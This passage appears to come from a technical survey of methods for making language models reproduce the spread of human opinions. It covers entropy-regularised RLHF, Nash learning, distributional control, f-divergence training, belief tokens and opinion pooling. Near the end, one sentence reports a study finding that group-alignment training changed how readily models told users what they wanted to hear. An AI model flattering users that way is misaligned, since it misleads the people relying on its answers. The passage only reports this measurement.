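Xiao and colleagues then looked for a term that would make the model's output match the reward model's preferences. Suppose the objective is Σ Q(k) [r(k) + g(Q(k))], where g is an unknown function of the answer's probability. At the optimum, raising any answer's probability slightly must have the same effect on the objective, since the probabilities have to sum to 1. This gives

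r(k) + g(Q(k)) + Q(k) g′(Q(k)) = constant

The desired output is Q(k) = exp(r(k)) / Σⱼ exp(r(j)), which means that r(k) equals log Q(k) plus a constant. Substituting this leaves

g(Q) + Q g′(Q) = −log Q + constant

The left side is the derivative of Q g(Q). Integrating both sides and dividing by Q gives g(Q) = −log Q + C₁ + C₂/Q. The terms in C₁ and C₂ add a fixed amount to the objective, so only −log Q matters. Its average over the model's answers is the entropy. For the group that is split 60/40, maximising the expected reward plus the entropy gives an output of exactly 60/40. This is equivalent to using the KL penalty with a uniform reference model and β = 1.

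The proof assumes that the model can represent any distribution and that training finds the best one. The result matches the reward model, so it matches people only if the reward model is accurate and the Bradley–Terry formula, or its extension to several answers, describes their choices. Xiao and colleagues want the match only for prompts where the answer is a matter of opinion.

Applying the method to whole texts often produced unreadable output. Perplexity, which is the inverse of a typical token's probability and is usually low for fluent text, was 2,344 for OPT-1.3B, compared with about 7 under the KL penalty. The likely cause is the enormous number of possible texts. Suppose a sensible reply has a reward 10 points higher than each of a million nonsensical ones. Each nonsensical reply is then 22,000 times less likely than the sensible one, but the million together are 45 times more likely.

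They therefore developed a conditional version, which uses the entropy term only where the reference model's probability is above a threshold and the KL penalty elsewhere. They tested thresholds between 0.1 and 0.5, which are far too high for the probability of a whole 100-token response, so they presumably applied them to individual tokens. Their proof covers whole responses and does not strictly apply to the token-level version.

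To test it, they again took pairs of responses and calculated the KL divergence of the language model's relative probabilities from the reward model's preferences. The table gives the results with the best threshold for each β.

| Model | β | KL penalty | Conditional entropy | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.1 | 1.53 | 1.33 | 13% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.5 | 1.98 | 1.46 | 26% |
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 2.23 | 1.57 | 30% |
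| OPT-1.3B | 0.1 | 1.16 | 0.68 | 41% |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.97 | 19% |
| OPT-1.3B | 1 | 1.17 | 0.89 | 24% |

The paper's headline results are the largest reduction for each model, from 2.23 to 1.57 and from 1.16 to 0.68. The second result is hard to interpret because the experiments divided the rewards by β. At β = 0.1, this division would make the target itself turn a 60/40 preference into 98/2. Xiao and colleagues justify the division as a possible correction to the scale of the learned rewards.

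Even 1.57 is a large divergence. If the reward model's preference between two responses were 90/10, a language model that gave them equal probability would score only 0.51. The method also lowered Llama's entropy at β = 1 from 1.05 to 0.79 and more than doubled the average length of its responses. These 2024 experiments show a closer match to a reward model but not more varied answers, and they did not compare the output with the views of real people.

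### Separating entropy from the reference model

Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty for the loss of diversity, whereas Korbak credits it with preventing collapse. Splitting the penalty into two parts largely reconciles them:

−β KL(Q‖Q₀) = β H(Q) + β Σ Q(k) log Q₀(k)

The first part rewards varied answers, which helps prevent collapse. The second rewards answers that the reference model considers likely, which keeps the text fluent but passes on that model's biases. A single β scales both parts, so strengthening one also strengthens the other.

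Soft Preference Learning, the method of Slocum and colleagues, gives the entropy its own weight, α. The optimal odds become

T(1)/T(2) = [Q₀(1)/Q₀(2)]^(β/α) × [P(1)/P(2)]^(1/α)

In one example, the group splits 60/40, the reference model splits 80/20 and β = 0.1. Ordinary training corresponds to α = 0.1 and produces a 99.6/0.4 split. Raising α to 1 produces a 63/37 split, and the reference model still has some influence, but much less.

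Experiments compared Soft Preference Learning with DPO by training Mistral-7B, a small open model, on human preferences between chatbot replies. Raising the temperature also makes a DPO model's replies more varied, but it acts on each token separately and soon produces gibberish. For all nine combinations of quality and diversity measures, Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off than changing the temperature. It also made the model less overconfident on two multiple-choice tests with correct answers. These experiments measure diversity and calibration, not how closely a model's outputs match the known distribution of a group's judgements.

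Slocum and colleagues got the best trade-offs from values of α between ordinary training and full proportionality. At α = 0.2, one of the settings they illustrate, the output in the example above would be 94/6, so a model tuned for quality may still greatly understate the minority. They suggest that quality falls at higher values of α because some disagreement in the data is random error, and favouring the majority helps remove it.

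*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes a different correction, which divides each reward by the current probability of the outcome. The optimal probabilities are then proportional to the rewards, and a KL penalty only moves the model from those proportions towards the reference model. Reproducing a 60/40 split would therefore require rewards in the ratio 60 to 40. The ratio between Bradley–Terry rewards is arbitrary, because adding a constant to all of them changes it without changing the preferences they describe. A developer would need to exponentiate them first.

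Even with a corrected target, maximising reward plus entropy still minimises a reverse KL, so training can be slow to restore an answer that the model almost never gives. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) makes a similar criticism of FlowRL, a method that trains reasoning models towards a reward-based target. Forward KL would avoid this problem but requires samples from the target, which are hard to obtain for whole texts.

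*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that training on right-or-wrong rewards pushes the model towards an ever smaller set of valid outputs when β is small and the assumption that the model can represent the target fails.

### Pairwise wins and first choices

A method that matched the reward model perfectly could still misrepresent the group. The share of people who prefer one answer to another is the same as the share who rank it first when there are only two answers, but the two shares can differ widely when there are three or more.

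Suppose one reply supports a policy, another opposes it and a third proposes a compromise. In the group, 45% of people rank support first, compromise second and opposition last, and another 45% have the reverse ranking. The remaining 10% put the compromise first and split evenly over second place. The compromise then beats each of the other replies by 55 to 45, while support and opposition tie. Bradley–Terry rewards fit all three results exactly, with the compromise 0.20 above the other two. The table shows what a model would learn from these rewards. The last column assumes a uniform reference model.

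| Reply | First choices | Reward plus entropy | KL penalty, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 45% | 31% | 11% |
| Compromise | 10% | 38% | 79% |
| Opposition | 45% | 31% | 11% |

The entropy term works as intended, but the output still makes a polarised group look moderate. Changing the training objective cannot fix this, because a group whose first choices really were split 31/38/31 could produce the same pairwise results. A developer who wants to match first choices has to ask people for them.

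Pairwise shares also combine different kinds of disagreement. A 60/40 result may come from two groups with firm preferences or from people who barely have a preference and would answer differently tomorrow. People may also choose a reply because it is clearer or more polite, even though they disagree with the view it expresses. Pairwise shares are a reasonable target for reproducing how often people prefer one reply to another, but a poor substitute for a survey of opinions.

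### Nash learning

Another response to the limits of reward models is to replace them with a preference model, which takes two answers and predicts the share of people who prefer the first. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) train such a model in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. They then look for a language model whose answers people would prefer at least half the time, on average, to those of any competing model. This is the Nash equilibrium of a game in which two models each give an answer and the more popular answer wins.

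A preference model can represent cycles, which a single reward per answer cannot. In a version of an example from Munos and colleagues, 30% of a group prefers answer 2 to answer 1, 35% prefers 1 to 3, and 35% prefers 3 to 2, and each subgroup is indifferent about the other pairs. Answer 2 then beats 1, 1 beats 3, and 3 beats 2. The Nash equilibrium gives answers 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 35%, 35% and 30%. Maximising a Bradley–Terry reward would always give answer 1, because its reward is slightly higher than the others.

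The contrast is weaker if ordinary training includes its usual KL penalty. With a uniform reference model and β = 0.1, the output probabilities would be about 45%, 23% and 32%, because the rewards are nearly equal. Munos and colleagues also add a similar penalty to their algorithm.

Without a cycle in the group's majority preferences, Nash learning can be just as one-sided as reward maximisation. In a group split 60/40, the majority answer wins 60% of the time against the other answer and ties with itself, so the equilibrium policy always gives that answer. In the example with the compromise, it always gives the compromise, which is the first choice of only 10% of the group.

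In *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied whether a different payoff could solve this. A player would receive some function of the share who prefer an answer, instead of the share itself. They proved that no smooth function can guarantee a unique equilibrium that matches the target distribution, even if the Bradley–Terry model is correct. For the equilibrium to be unique, every answer the opponent might give must lead to the same expected payoff. A single payoff function would have to meet this condition for every possible target distribution, and no smooth function does.

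Matching becomes possible, however, if the payoff can also depend on the number of possible answers. For a two-answer question and a group split 60/40, a player could receive 1 when both players give the same answer, −0.67 when it gives the majority answer and the other player gives the minority answer, and −1.5 for the reverse. The equilibrium is then 60/40. Shi and colleagues consider this impractical for language models because the number of possible texts is huge and unknown. The exception could apply to multiple-choice surveys, where the number of answers is known, but if the group's shares are also available, cross-entropy is a much simpler way to match them.

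The impossibility result covers games based on pairwise preferences alone, so it also leaves out games with an added entropy term. If the Bradley–Terry model holds and the payoff is the log odds that people prefer one answer to the other, the payoff is the difference between the two answers' rewards. The opponent's reward then does not affect the best strategy, and adding the first player's entropy gives the same objective as Xiao and colleagues' method, with the same matching output under the same assumptions.

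## Matching distributions over whole texts

Chatbots usually answer in sentences rather than choosing from a list. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens, so nobody can tabulate what share of a group would write each one. Even two people who agree will almost never use the same words. To apply a divergence to texts, a developer can sort them into classes by meaning and compare the share in each class, or write a formula that gives every text a target probability.

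### Classes of meaning

Mohri, Schneider and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning*, define classes with an extraction function E, which takes a text x and returns the answer it gives. The model's probability for answer k is the total probability of all the texts that give it:

Q(k) = Σ Q(x), over all texts x with E(x) = k

Their experiments use maths problems and trivia questions, but k could just as well be a level of trust in the local newspaper.

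A KL divergence over texts divides into a part for the answers and a part for the wording:

KL over texts = KL over answers + Σ P(k) × (KL between the wordings of answer k)

The wording part can easily be much larger than the other. If a model's style differs from people's by 0.05 nats per token, that adds 5 nats over 100 tokens, while model A's total error on the newspaper question was 0.580 nats. A large divergence over texts may therefore reflect only a difference in style.

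Training on the classes alone would not determine the wording, so Mohri and colleagues add a KL penalty for departing from the reference model Q₀. They prove that if each answer k has a weight w(k), the best model's probabilities are proportional to Q₀(x) w(E(x)). All texts that give the same answer get the same multiplier, so the model keeps the reference model's relative probabilities for different wordings within each class. To match a group, the multiplier for answer k should be P(k)/Q₀(k), the group's share divided by the reference model's.

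### Generative distributional control

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, had earlier developed a more general target of this kind, known as generative distributional control (GDC). The developer chooses features φᵢ(x) of a text and states what the average of each should be. A feature might be 1 for a biography of a woman and 0 for any other, with a required average of 0.5. Of all the distributions that meet the requirements, the target is the one with the smallest KL(P‖Q₀). It has the form

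P(x) = Q₀(x) exp(Σᵢ λᵢ φᵢ(x)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1 and the numbers λᵢ are set so that the averages come out right. This resembles the implicit target of the KL penalty, except that the developer states the proportions and derives the weights from them.

To see why no other distribution does better, let C be any distribution that meets the same requirements. The log ratio log[P(x)/Q₀(x)] depends on x only through the features, and C and P have the same average features, so the log ratio has the same average under both. Its average under P is KL(P‖Q₀), and its average under C is KL(C‖Q₀) − KL(C‖P). Therefore

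KL(C‖Q₀) = KL(P‖Q₀) + KL(C‖P)

The last term is never negative, so C is at least as far from the reference model as P is.

Khalifa and colleagues applied this to a version of GPT-2 that wrote biographies, only 7.4% of them about women. Raising that share to 50% requires exp(λ) to be 0.926/0.074, or 12.5. After division by Z, each biography of a woman is 6.8 times as likely under the target distribution as under the original model, and every other biography is 0.54 times as likely.

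Scoring a text under this target is easy, but generating one is hard because a language model writes one token at a time, and under P the probability of each next token depends on how many of the possible continuations would be about a woman. One way to sample from P is to generate drafts with the reference model, keep all those about women and discard 92% of the rest, which takes about seven drafts per biography. If every text had to contain a word that appears in only six texts out of 100,000, this method would take about 17,000 drafts per text.

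Khalifa and colleagues instead train a new model Q to approximate P by minimising forward KL. The gradient is an average over texts from P, which they can't sample from, so they sample from another model R and weight each text by P(x)/R(x). R starts as the reference model, and they replace it with the current Q whenever Q is closer to P than R is.

Developers have the opposite problem with human-written text, because they have samples from the target but no formula for its probabilities. Ordinary fine-tuning still minimises forward KL, but reverse KL contains log P(x), which is unknown. Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *InverseRLignment*, estimate reverse KL by training a second network to distinguish human texts from the model's.

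With GDC, the share of biographies about women rose to about 36%, well short of 50%. Part of the shortfall may come from the target itself, because the procedure that finds λ stops when the squared error in the average features falls below 0.01, which for a single feature allows an error of 10 percentage points. Similarly, in a test with four professions, science rose from 1.5% to 20% of biographies and art from about 10% to 32%, although the target for each was 40%. Business and sports ended within two points of their 10% targets.

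Matching a target distribution is very different from maximising a text's score under it. In a test that required very positive texts, Khalifa and colleagues also trained a model to maximise the score given by the target formula. All 10,000 of its samples were the same sentence, which thanked readers for supporting journalism.

### Training with any f-divergence

Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, extended the method from forward KL to every f-divergence and called the result f-DPG, after the distributional policy gradient (DPG) algorithm that GDC uses. They write the divergence as Σ P(x) f(Q(x)/P(x)), with the model on top of the ratio. Differentiating each term gives f′(Q(x)/P(x)) ∇Q(x), and ∇Q(x) equals Q(x) ∇log Q(x), so

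∇D_f(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) f′(Q(x)/P(x)) ∇log Q(x)

The sum is an average over texts the model writes, so nobody has to sample from P. It also has the same form as the gradient in ordinary reinforcement learning, with −f′(Q(x)/P(x)) in place of the reward. Go and colleagues call this quantity a pseudo-reward because it changes as the model does.

The table gives the pseudo-rewards, shifted so that those with a definite value at Q = P are zero there. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the average gradient. The JS row uses the paper's version, which is twice the JS divergence defined earlier.

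| Divergence | Pseudo-reward | P/Q = 1,000 | P/Q = 1/1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | P/Q − 1 | 999 | −1.0 |
| Reverse KL | log(P/Q) | 6.9 | −6.9 |
| Total variation | ½ if P > Q, −½ if P < Q | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| JS | log[(1 + P/Q)/2] | 6.2 | −0.7 |

Only total variation has a reward that is bounded both above and below. The JS reward is bounded below and grows slowly as the ratio becomes large, while the forward-KL reward grows in proportion to the ratio.

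This matters because of sampling. Suppose again that a fifth of the group gives an answer to which the model assigns a probability of 0.001. The forward-KL gradient for that answer is −0.199, which a developer can calculate exactly on a multiple-choice question. If the answer is a class of texts, the developer has to estimate the gradient from samples. About 999 samples in 1,000 contribute almost nothing, and the other one contributes −199. The estimate is still right on average, but a single text can outweigh the rest of its batch. Under JS the same text contributes −4.6, so finding the rare answer no longer disrupts the rest of the training, though JS doesn't make it any easier to find.

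### Results of f-DPG and later evidence

Go and colleagues tested four divergences on thirteen tasks, including writing positive text, using a given word, balancing the gender of people in biographies, summarising news accurately and writing code that compiles. Most of the experiments used the smallest GPT-2, whose size the paper gives as both 117 million and 127 million parameters. On the positive-text task they also trained larger versions, up to 1.5 billion parameters, and the ranking of the divergences stayed broadly the same.

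Go and colleagues' most surprising result was that, on the tasks that required a particular word, models trained on forward KL ended further from the target than models trained on the other divergences, even when the distance was measured by forward KL. JS did best overall on the positive-text task and offered a good compromise between meeting the goal and keeping the texts varied, so they recommend it as a default.

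Forward KL seems to do poorly mainly because of noise. It still lagged when the model could represent the target exactly, so limited capacity can't be the whole explanation. Larger batches reduced the noise but didn't close the gap. Noise also helps reconcile the result with the finding by Strauss and colleagues that JS is a poor loss for teaching a model things it almost never writes. In distillation, the teacher supplies a probability for every possible next token, so forward KL doesn't depend on happening to sample the right one.

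The other divergences had weaknesses too. On the positive-text task, training with reverse KL gave the lowest reverse KL but did badly on the other three measures, and the texts were less varied. Total variation struggled when the model was already close to the target. It gives every text a reward of plus or minus one half, however small the remaining error, so the updates stay noisy. One such task was to make GPT-2 write about Muslims with as much regard as about Christians, as scored by a classifier. The average score for texts about Muslims started at 68% of the score for Christians and reached 80%.

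GPT-2 is now an old model, and later work supports the explanation better than it supports JS. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) used f-DPG to train a 7-billion-parameter model that writes mathematical proofs for Lean, a program that checks them. Their target distribution keeps the original model's correct proofs in the same relative proportions and drops the incorrect ones. They used α-divergences, a subfamily of f-divergences that runs from forward KL at α = 0 to reverse KL at α = 1 and does not include JS.

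At α = 0.25, the model was more likely than any other model tested to find at least one correct proof in 256 attempts. With α near 1, it matched standard reinforcement learning on single attempts but lost the ability to solve some hard problems. Training was unstable at α = 0.5 and below unless the pseudo-rewards were capped, in this case at 10. A cap therefore lets a developer use something close to forward KL without its noise, but it also weakens the push towards the texts the model most underweights.

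Kruszewski and colleagues attribute the loss of variety in reinforcement learning to reverse KL. Their results suggest it may have another cause, because reinforcement learning with a strong KL penalty also preserved more variety than training without one. In any case, correct proofs are a simpler target than a divided group's opinions, since any mixture of correct proofs is acceptable.

### Choosing a belief before writing

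A developer can avoid most of the sampling noise by having the model state a view before it writes. Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *No Preference Left Behind*, call their version Group Distributional Preference Optimization (GDPO). The model first produces a token for a belief b and a short description of it, and then writes a reply y to the question x:

Q(y|x) = Σ_b Q(b|x) Q(y|b, x)

There are only a few beliefs, so the first factor is an ordinary multiple-choice distribution. The training loss includes the usual log loss for the stated belief and the KL divergence between the belief tokens' probabilities and the share of the group holding each belief. For the second factor, GDPO applies direct preference optimisation (DPO) with the belief in the prompt. A reply that opposes a policy then counts as better when the stated belief is opposition and worse when it is support. In ordinary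 DPO these judgements conflict because the prompt doesn't include the belief. Yao and colleagues found that ordinary DPO moved the model further from minority preferences as training continued.

They built training dialogues from GlobalOpinionQA for the United States, Pakistan and South Africa. GPT-3.5 rephrased the survey questions and wrote a reply for each answer, and each country's survey results determined how often each belief was preferred. The table shows the results for Pythia-2.8B, the larger of two old models they trained. "Match" is the percentage of replies that GPT-4o judged to contain the stated belief.

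| Method | JS distance: US | Pakistan | South Africa | Match: US | Pakistan | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.122 | 0.126 | 0.137 | 47% | 44% | 44% |
| DPO | 0.352 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 47% | 39% | 47% |
| GDPO | 0.068 | 0.083 | 0.087 | 58% | 57% | 59% |

GDPO had the lowest JS distance in all three countries. It also did best on film reviews, where the belief was a rating from 1 to 5 and the target was the distribution of Amazon users' ratings.

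However, the JS distance covers only the belief tokens, and more than 40% of the replies did not express the belief that the model had just stated. Suppose that a model's belief tokens match the newspaper group exactly, at (0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10), but that 40% of its replies say "a fair amount" whatever the token. The views in the text are then (0.24, 0.58, 0.12, 0.06). The JS distance of the tokens is zero, while the total variation distance between the text and the group is 0.28. The text could still match the group if mismatches in different directions cancelled out, but the JS distance would be zero in that case too.

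### Steering tokens for repeated generation

In *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning* (ACL, July 2026), Jiang, Keleg and colleagues build on GDPO. They asked models about people in 39 British and American occupations, 100 times per occupation, and compared the distribution of gender, race or sentiment in the answers with a target. For gender, one target was the real share of men and women in the occupation and another was an even split. For race and sentiment, the target was always an even split.

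The method adds a steering token for each category, such as "0" for male and "1" for female. The loss is the sum of the forward KL from the target to the steering tokens' probabilities and a preference loss called Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO). The KTO term trains the model to give answers that agree with their steering tokens. It uses responses individually labelled as desirable or undesirable instead of comparing responses in pairs.

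Jiang and colleagues report the mean absolute error per category, which isn't comparable between attributes with different numbers of categories. With an even target, a model that always gives the same answer scores 0.50 for two genders but 0.32 for five racial categories. The table therefore shows their results for Qwen2.5-7B as total variation, calculated by multiplying each error by half the number of categories. The last row is the average distance that chance alone would cause in 100 runs.

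| Method | UK gender, real | UK gender, even | Race, even | Sentiment, even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Prompt stating the target | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| DPO | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| KL and KTO | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Noise floor | at most 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

With an ordinary prompt, the model gave almost everyone in a given occupation the same race. Stating the target in the prompt often made the results worse. Each run is independent, so the model can't balance its answers against earlier ones and has to randomise. Meister and colleagues' coin-flip test showed that language models do this badly. The combined method did best in all four columns and almost reached the noise floor for an even gender split. Ordinary fine-tuning on examples in the right proportions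 was often a close second, and on the even American gender target it was slightly better for this model.

DPO had an error of exactly 0.500 with all four models on both targets that called for an even gender split, which means it gave each occupation a single gender. Jiang and colleagues take this as confirmation that preference optimisation is mode-seeking, but that can't be the full explanation. Each gender was preferred in half of their training pairs, and when preferences are evenly split, DPO's optimum is the reference model's own distribution. The collapse therefore probably came from the way training proceeded. Their own method usually did much worse without the KL term, and replacing KTO with DPO sometimes produced the same collapse.

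The method was much less successful with longer texts. Jiang and colleagues asked for stories about a day in the life of someone in each occupation and had a larger model, Qwen3-30B, classify them. On the even British target, Qwen2.5-7B's gender error was 0.34 both before and after training. For sentiment, the total variation distance fell from 0.63 to 0.48 with Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.45 to 0.20 with a smaller model. The share of men closely followed the probability of the "male" token in short answers, but in stories the model's usual associations between jobs and genders seem to have overridden the token.

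### Errors in sorting texts into views

All these methods need a way to decide which view a text expresses, and mistakes in that step can't be detected from the divergence. Suppose a classifier recognises 70% of the texts that distrust a newspaper and wrongly labels 5% of the others as distrustful. A group in which 20% express distrust will appear to have 18%, and a model that never expresses it will appear to have 5%. The total variation distance between the labels is 0.13, although the true distance is 0.20. If the classifier has the same error rates on both sets of texts, its mistakes can shrink an f-divergence but not increase it, for the same reason that merging answers can't increase it.

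If the target comes from a survey, only the model's texts pass through the classifier, and the error can go in either direction. In this example, a model that expresses distrust as often as the group will seem to express it too rarely. Training the model until 20% of its texts are labelled as expressing distrust would raise the true share to 23%.

Classifier errors matter most when training makes a rare class common. Suppose the classifier behind the 7.4% figure for biographies of women finds 95% of them but mislabels 3% of the biographies of men. Only 4.8% of the original biographies are then about women, and 39% of those labelled "female" are about men. A model that exactly reaches the GDC target scales up the probability of every text labelled "female", including the mislabelled ones. The labels would split 50/50, with a divergence of zero, but only 31% of the biographies would be about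 women.

Checking the classifier before training the model would not reveal this. In the example, the classifier mislabels 3% of the biographies of men before training and 28% after, because training makes the misleading ones much more common. Developers therefore need people to label a fresh sample of the trained model's texts. Developers can then use those labels to correct the estimated shares, as Kostikova and colleagues did for parliamentary speeches.

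For texts that are hard to sort, Mohri and colleagues instead describe scoring how much any two texts disagree. They used such scores to make a model's answers more consistent, but one could also use them in the energy distance to compare a model's texts with a group's without fixed classes. The result would still depend on whether the scores reflect differences of opinion or only of wording.

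## Combining several groups into one target

A developer may have a separate answer distribution for each country, party or age group and want one model to answer for all of them. If the developer trains the model to minimise its average divergence from these distributions, the choice of divergence determines the rule for combining them. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) similarly describes the loss function in preference training as implementing an "implicit social choice rule". *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proposes deliberately choosing a rule for its properties, then training the model to match the rule's output as closely as possible.

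### The linear pool and the logarithmic pool

Let P_g be the distribution of group g and w_g its weight, with weights that sum to 1. Let P̄(k) = Σ_g w_g P_g(k) be the weighted arithmetic mean of the groups' shares. Splitting the logarithm in each forward KL, then adding and subtracting the entropy of P̄, gives

Σ_g w_g KL(P_g‖Q) = KL(P̄‖Q) + [H(P̄) − Σ_g w_g H(P_g)]

The term in square brackets doesn't depend on the model. By Gibbs' inequality the other term is smallest at Q = P̄, so the best model gives the arithmetic mean, known as the linear pool.

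For reverse KL, the weighted logarithms combine into a product:

Σ_g w_g KL(Q‖P_g) = Σ_k Q(k) log [Q(k) / Π_g P_g(k)^w_g]

The products do not sum to 1. Let Z be their sum, and let G(k) be the product for answer k divided by Z. The right side is then KL(Q‖G) − log Z, so the best model is Q = G, the normalised geometric mean, also called the logarithmic pool.

Suppose two equally weighted groups answer a yes-or-no question, one with (0.9, 0.1) and the other with (0.4, 0.6). The linear pool is (0.65, 0.35). The geometric means are √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.600 and √(0.1 × 0.6) = 0.245, and dividing each by their sum, 0.845, gives a logarithmic pool of about (0.71, 0.29). This pool is closer to the first group because that group's answers are more lopsided.

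*A Kullback-Leibler View of Linear and Log-Linear Pools* (Abbas, 2009) uses the two directions of KL in this way to combine experts' beliefs. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) extends the result to every Bregman divergence. The answer is always the linear pool when the model is in the second position, as in forward KL, but it depends on the divergence when the model is in the first. Squared differences in probability give the linear pool either way.

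Measures that satisfy the triangle inequality, such as total variation and the Wasserstein distance, can favour the largest group much more strongly. Suppose one group has a weight w above one half and the model starts by matching it exactly. Moving the model a distance d away from that group adds wd to the weighted average distance. The move brings the model at most d closer to any other group, so it lowers the average by at most (1 − w)d, which is less than wd. The model that minimises the average distance therefore matches the largest group exactly, regardless of the other groups' judgements.

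### What a single distribution costs

The term in square brackets is the JS divergence of the groups' distributions, extended from two equally weighted distributions to any number with any weights. In the example, the linear pool's entropy is 0.647 nats and the groups' entropies are 0.325 and 0.673, which average 0.499. The difference is 0.148 nats, and no model that gives everyone the same distribution can have a lower average forward KL from these two groups.

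This figure also measures how much of the disagreement lies between the groups. Of the 0.647 nats of entropy in the combined population, 0.148, or 23%, comes from differences between the groups and the rest from disagreement within them.

If the prompt names the group, the model can learn a separate distribution for each group, and the whole 0.148 nats can disappear. The 0.499 nats within the groups should stay, since a model that matches both groups has to reproduce it. Conditioning on the group also makes the weights less important. Any positive weights lead to the same optimum if the model can match every group; otherwise, the weights influence which groups get the larger errors.

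Real models achieve only part of this. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) compares an unsteered model with persona prompts and with OpinionGPT, a model fine-tuned to answer as particular demographic groups. OpinionGPT came closer than the unsteered model to the survey answers of every subgroup, and persona prompts did so for every subgroup except liberals. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) aligned four models to 13 demographic groups by three methods. Some groups gained more than others even with matched training budgets. The training also changed how sycophantic the models were (how readily they told users what they wanted to hear), even on prompts that gave no hint of a group.

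### How an average hides a minority

Now suppose the first group makes up 90% of the population and the second 10%, so the population's distribution is (0.85, 0.15). A model that reproduces this distribution has a divergence of zero from the population and an average forward KL of 0.063 nats from the groups. These two figures don't show how poorly the model fits the minority group. Its forward KL is 0.011 from the majority group but 0.530 from the minority group, nearly as bad as model A's 0.580 on the newspaper question.

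A model that does condition on the group can have the same problem. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of two equally large groups, one in which 80% choose option A and one in which 20% do. A model that swaps the two figures matches the combined population's 50% exactly, but its total variation distance from each group is 0.60.

### Properties that separate the pools

Most of the theory of pooling concerns experts. *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) reviews methods for merging several experts' probabilities into one distribution, and later work characterizes each method by the properties it satisfies.

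The best-known difference between the linear and logarithmic pools is that a single group can veto an answer in the logarithmic pool. If any group with a positive weight gives an answer zero probability, the logarithmic pool does too, however popular the answer is with other groups. In the linear pool, an answer keeps some probability as long as one group with a positive weight supports it. Ortega (2024), in *And, Or, and the Two KL Projections*, compares the two directions of KL to the logical operations AND and OR for this reason. If every answer is vetoed by at least one group, the logarithmic pool does not exist. Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues (2022), in *Fusion of Probability Density Functions*, note that its definition usually requires every probability to be positive.

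A veto is risky with survey data because a recorded zero may be an accident of sampling, especially when only a few people judge each case. Replacing zeros with small numbers doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the first group's recorded answers are (1, 0) and the second's are still (0.4, 0.6). With equal weights, the linear pool gives "no" 30%. The logarithmic pool gives it 1.2% if the researcher replaces the zero with 0.0001, and 0.12% if the replacement is 0.000001.

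The logarithmic pool also depends on how finely the researcher divides the answers. Suppose that two groups' answers are split (0.40, 0.55, 0.05) and (0.40, 0.05, 0.55) among "trust", "not much" and "not at all". In both groups 40% trust the newspaper, and the linear pool also gives "trust" 40%. The logarithmic pool gives it 55%, because the groups disagree about the other two answers. If the researcher merges those two answers before pooling, the logarithmic pool gives "trust" 40% as well. According to Neyman and Roughgarden, with more than two outcomes the linear pool is the only one that preserves unanimous distributions and makes the probability of any set of answers depend only on the groups' probabilities for that set.

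One advantage of the logarithmic pool is that it gives the same result whether the groups update on shared evidence before or after pooling. If new evidence halves everybody's odds of "yes" in the original example, the logarithmic pool gives "yes" 55% either way, while the linear pool gives 53% if the groups update first and 48% if they pool first. Neyman and Roughgarden also prove a guarantee for the logarithmic pool as a forecast. In this example, its log score is 0.168 nats better than the experts' average score, whichever answer turns out to be true. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) notes that linear pooling is far more common, although logarithmic pooling often does better in practice.

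These advantages matter when experts are estimating the same unknown fact, but groups with different opinions aren't doing that. The share of a combined population that says "yes" is the weighted sum of the groups' shares, so the linear pool is the right target for a model that should represent that population. Dietrich and List (2014) make a similar distinction in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*. They argue that linear pooling can be justified on procedural grounds, as a fair way of combining opinions, but not on epistemic grounds, as a good way of finding the truth.

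A developer can end up with the other pool by accident. Averaging the probabilities of several group-specific models gives the linear pool, but averaging their logits gives the logarithmic one. The choice between one reward model and several has the same effect. If one reward model is trained on both groups' choices, maximising reward plus entropy gives the linear pool, (0.65, 0.35). If each group has its own reward model, the reward gaps between "yes" and "no" are log 9 = 2.20 and log(2/3) = −0.41, which average 0.90. Maximising the average reward plus entropy then gives the logarithmic pool, (0.71, 0.29).

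### Answering like a randomly chosen person

A model that matches the linear pool behaves as if it picked a member of the population at random for each question and gave that person's answer. Social choice theorists call this rule random dictatorship. *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) describes it as putting everyone's ballot in a hat, drawing one, and choosing its top-ranked option.

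The rule gives voters no reason to lie, because a ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then its first choice wins. This property is called strategy-proofness. Gibbard proved that when voters rank the options without ties, every strategy-proof rule is a lottery over simpler rules, each of which either depends on only one voter's ballot or restricts the outcome to a fixed pair of options. If there are at least three options and the rule must also never choose an option that everyone ranks below some other one, only lotteries over dictators remain. The obvious fair version gives every voter the same chance. The assumption about ties matters, since *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) proves that no extension of the rule to voters who are indifferent between options keeps both properties.

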